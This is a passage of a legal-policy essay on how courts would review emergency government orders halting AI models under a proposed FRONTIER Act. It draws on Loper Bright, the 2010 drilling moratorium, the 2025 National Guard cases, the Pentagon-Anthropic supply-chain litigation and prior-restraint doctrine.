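Under these cases, a finding is easier to challenge for what it omits than for what it predicts. The model finding put the chance of mass casualties at 9 percent and stated that the evidence for that figure was weak. A judge would probably accept that, because courts following *Baltimore Gas* look favourably on findings that are open about uncertainty. But if Calder had shown at its hearing that both test teams used the same flawed guide, and the finding never mentioned this, Calder would have a good chance of winning.

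### Which questions belong to the judge

For forty years, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consider the agency's view. They still defer on facts and on policy choices that Congress has left to the agency.

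The table applies that division to the FRONTIER Act.

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does "imminent" mean that the harm must come soon? | The judge |
| Is help "publicly available" if a rival's model gives it? | The judge |
| Can Calder 4 give accurate advice on the weapon? | The Secretary, if the evidence reasonably supports the answer |
| How likely is the advice to lead to mass casualties? | The Secretary, with the most deference |
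| Is a 9 percent chance a "material" risk? | Disputed |

The last question, whether 9 percent is "material", is the hardest because it mixes law and judgment. The government would argue that Congress chose a flexible word so that the Secretary could weigh the size of the danger. Under *Loper Bright*, words such as "appropriate" can give an agency that discretion. Calder would answer that "material" has a legal meaning and that a judge can decide whether 9 percent is enough. Most judges would probably set an outer limit and let the Secretary choose within it. Congress could remove the doubt by defining the term or by expressly authorising the Secretary to define it in a published rule.

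As in the asylum case, a court can overturn a decision that applied the wrong legal test, whatever the evidence. If the facts satisfy both readings of "imminent", a cautious Secretary would therefore explain why.

### The 2010 drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and started an enormous spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Five weeks later the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, stopped work on 33 exploratory wells and suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. Federal law allowed him to act on a threat of serious, irreparable or immediate harm. Hornbeck, which carried supplies to the rigs, sued.

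Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on June 22. He accepted that the spill was a disaster, but he found no explanation of why one rig's failure showed that all the others were dangerous. The moratorium applied to wells in more than 500 feet of water, although the draft that outside engineers had reviewed used 1,000 feet. The final report also implied that the engineers had endorsed the moratorium, which several of them publicly denied. The department's inspector general later traced that false impression to White House edits.

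Hornbeck's victory did little to restart drilling. On July 12 Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued another, with a longer explanation and more evidence, which lasted until October. Feldman held the department in contempt for evading his order, but an appeals court reversed him because the order had not forbidden a new moratorium.

Feldman was right about the misleading report. He may have asked too much on the other point, since investigators were still working out why the well had failed and nobody yet knew which rigs shared the fault. In January 2011 a presidential commission concluded that the causes were systemic and cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. An official responding to a serious incident with one AI model faces the same difficulty. The FRONTIER Act avoids a blanket moratorium by requiring a finding about a particular developer's model, but if three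 companies have copied the same training method, the Secretary would need evidence for each.

### A finding by the President

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President, so nobody can use it to challenge a presidential decision as arbitrary. If Congress gave the halt power to the President, a developer could still argue that a halt violated the Constitution or fell outside the statute. But the President would have little duty to explain the evidence unless Congress wrote that duty into the law.

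The National Guard cases of 2025 show how much review remains. President Donald Trump took control of state Guard troops and sent them to cities with protests against immigration enforcement, under a law that applies when the President is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". In June the Ninth Circuit let him keep the troops in Los Angeles. It asked only whether his decision reflected a colourable assessment of the facts and law within a "range of honest judgment". The court found it sufficient that the government had evidence of protesters throwing concrete at officers and using dumpsters as battering rams.

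The phrase comes from *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the governor of Texas. He had declared martial law to limit production in an oil field, and the Court found that no real emergency had justified it.

In October Judge Karin Immergut applied the same test to Portland, Oregon, where the protests had been small for weeks, and found the President's account "simply untethered to the facts". A Ninth Circuit panel paused her order because she had discounted violence from earlier in the summer. The government then admitted overstating the number of federal officers it had sent to Portland, a figure the panel had relied on, and the full court voted to rehear the case. After a trial that autumn, Immergut ruled against the government again.

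In Chicago, Judge April Perry did not believe the government's description of the protests, partly because grand jurors had refused to indict people whom officers had arrested. But when the case reached the Supreme Court in December 2025, the majority barely discussed the evidence. It concluded that "regular forces" probably meant the military, and that the government had not identified any law allowing the military to carry out law enforcement in Illinois, so it left Perry's order in place. The ruling was interim, but about a week later Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities.

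These cases suggest that a President's finding about an AI model would survive if it had some honest basis in recent facts. An emergency that existed in June might not justify an order in October. The test would do little to expose an exaggerated claim unless a court could examine witnesses. The Portland error was discovered only because the litigation continued. The FRONTIER Act sensibly gives the power to the Secretary instead.

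### One label, two courts

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a judicial test of an emergency finding about an AI company. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one label in California and the other in Washington, and the courts reached opposite results.

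The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no basis for that label even with "maximum deference". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the official negotiating with Anthropic wrote the memorandum, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

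The government's reasons also changed. On March 17 the same official warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk of a harmful update, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The government's conduct didn't match its stated fear. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and immediately after it his department was still pursuing a contract with the company. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

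She also objected that Hegseth had merely asserted that no less intrusive measure was available. The statute required him to consider alternatives and describe them to Congress, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show that he had. One obvious alternative was to leave Claude out of future contracts.

The other statute, from 2018, is broader. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the opinion, explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the statute does not require bad motives. It found "ample support"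 for the risk because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, even though the company has no remote off-switch.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed with words such as "sabotage", meant something deceptive, and that openly enforcing a contract did not qualify. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling while Congress's own words described different threats.

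The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the narrower definition. Almost the same evidence that failed to show a risk of sabotage was enough to show, under the broader definition, that a supplier could change its product. Lin's reasoning is more persuasive on the evidence, since the definition the D.C. Circuit applied against Anthropic could cover any company that updates its software. But if Congress wrote so broad a definition, a judge cannot narrow it just because the record is thin. Drafters of a halt power should expect courts to enforce a loose trigger as readily as a strict one.

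The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Lin saw no urgency, but the D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic could respond afterwards because the government needed to move quickly. It also held that any statutory error was harmless because Hegseth later considered and rejected Anthropic's objections. This reasoning would help a Secretary who skipped notice before a provisional order. It also gives officials a reason to act before hearing objections, since people are rarely persuaded to reverse a decision they have already made.

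Neither dispute is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's litigation database page, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The outcome matters for AI emergencies because the same court would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act and every challenge under the AI Kill Switch Act.

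Court review can also be slow. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war. The court agreed to expedite the case but still took 200 days from petition to decision. A final order under the FRONTIER Act would have lapsed or needed renewal at least once in that time.

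### When the Constitution could demand more proof

The First Amendment's protection of free speech could raise the standard of proof well above anything in either bill. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before it is published. In June 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. Justice Potter Stewart, whose opinion is often treated as the test, would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

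That trigger requires nearly certain proof that the harm will happen. A finding that put the chance of mass casualties at 9 percent would not meet it.

One judge accepted less proof when the subject was a weapon. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had relied on public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article because he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe a cherished right, but wrongly ruling for it could lead to nuclear annihilation. He weighed the two errors as the threshold formula does, but put no figure on the probability.

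*Progressive* is a weak precedent. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The case also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once another has the same material.

These cases apply to AI only if an order restricts speech, and people disagree about whether it would. Developers can point to decisions that treat source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Publishing a model's weights also gives researchers information to study. The best reply is that people use the weights to run the model rather than to learn what the developer thinks, and the danger comes from what the model does when it runs.

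In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs as speech, but let the law restrict what the program did as long as the restriction served a substantial interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. Courts would probably treat model weights similarly. The Secretary would then have to prove a real danger and explain why a narrower order would not work, but would not have to show that disaster was certain. Strong evidence of the model's ability, such as the two independent tests of Calder 4, would matter more than the precise forecast.

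The kind of restriction also matters. An order against publishing weights looks most like a prior restraint, while a ban on internal use looks least like one because the developer isn't communicating with anyone. An order that stopped a chatbot from discussing a subject would fall in between, and the developer and its users would both argue that the government was choosing which answers people may read.

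If a court did treat a halt as a prior restraint on speech, the FRONTIER Act's ban on early review would be more vulnerable than its standard of proof. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof there. A 45-day order that no judge may examine meets neither requirement. The power would be much easier to defend if developers could challenge a provisional order against publication within a few days.

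### How closely judges should look

Supporters of deference to officials argue that judges are slow, know little about AI and are not held responsible if a disaster occurs. Supporters of closer review reply that officials also get things wrong, sometimes deliberately, and that without such review no court would have examined the Pentagon's four-page memorandum.

Whether courts should review emergency orders closely or defer to officials depends partly on how often the orders are unjustified. Suppose closer review would lift 75 percent of unjustified orders and 20 percent of justified ones, while deferential review would lift 30 percent and 5 percent. If 20 of every 100 orders are unjustified, closer review lifts 9 more unjustified orders and 12 more justified ones. That makes it the worse choice if a missed emergency does much more harm than a mistaken halt. If half of all orders are unjustified,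 the additional orders lifted include three unjustified ones for every justified one. The case for closer review is then stronger, though the harm from a large enough disaster could still outweigh the benefit.

A judge can apply different levels of scrutiny to different parts of the finding. Judges are good at checking whether a test took place, whether two reports came from one source, and whether a reason existed before the decision or was added afterwards. They have no special ability to say whether a 9 percent forecast should have been 4 percent. A court that reviewed the evidence closely and deferred on the forecast would have caught the faults in the Pentagon's memorandum without having to predict the future. Congress could write this approach into the FRONTIER Act by requiring substantial evidence for each essential fact about the model and keeping the arbitrary-and-capricious test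 for the rest.

Federal judges may also appoint their own experts, as Judge Sam Pointer did in 1996 for thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. His four scientists found no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases in question, but they took about two years. An AI case would need a standing list of specialists who already have security clearances and no financial ties to developers. They would explain the record to the judge, since a judge who relied on their new tests would be making a fresh decision instead of reviewing the Secretary's.

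A judge who finds a mistake can send the decision back without lifting the order. Under the usual approach, set out by the D.C. Circuit in *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the judge weighs how serious the mistake is against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause. If the Secretary had failed to answer Calder's objection about the grading guide, the judge could leave the halt in place for ten days while the Secretary answered it. This is a good way to avoid releasing a dangerous model because of a flaw in the written explanation. But an agency has little reason to fix its mistake without a deadline, so the order should end automatically if the agency misses it.

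Courts can move quickly in urgent cases. The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, 15 days after the government first sued, and the TikTok case a week after hearing argument. Justice John Harlan complained that his colleagues had been "almost irresponsibly feverish" in the Pentagon Papers case, and a judge who has to understand an unfamiliar model should have more time. A reasonable rule would give the Secretary five days to file the record and the district court 30 days to rule. The judge should review renewals more strictly, because by then the Secretary has had months to gather evidence and the emergency no longer excuses a lack of it.
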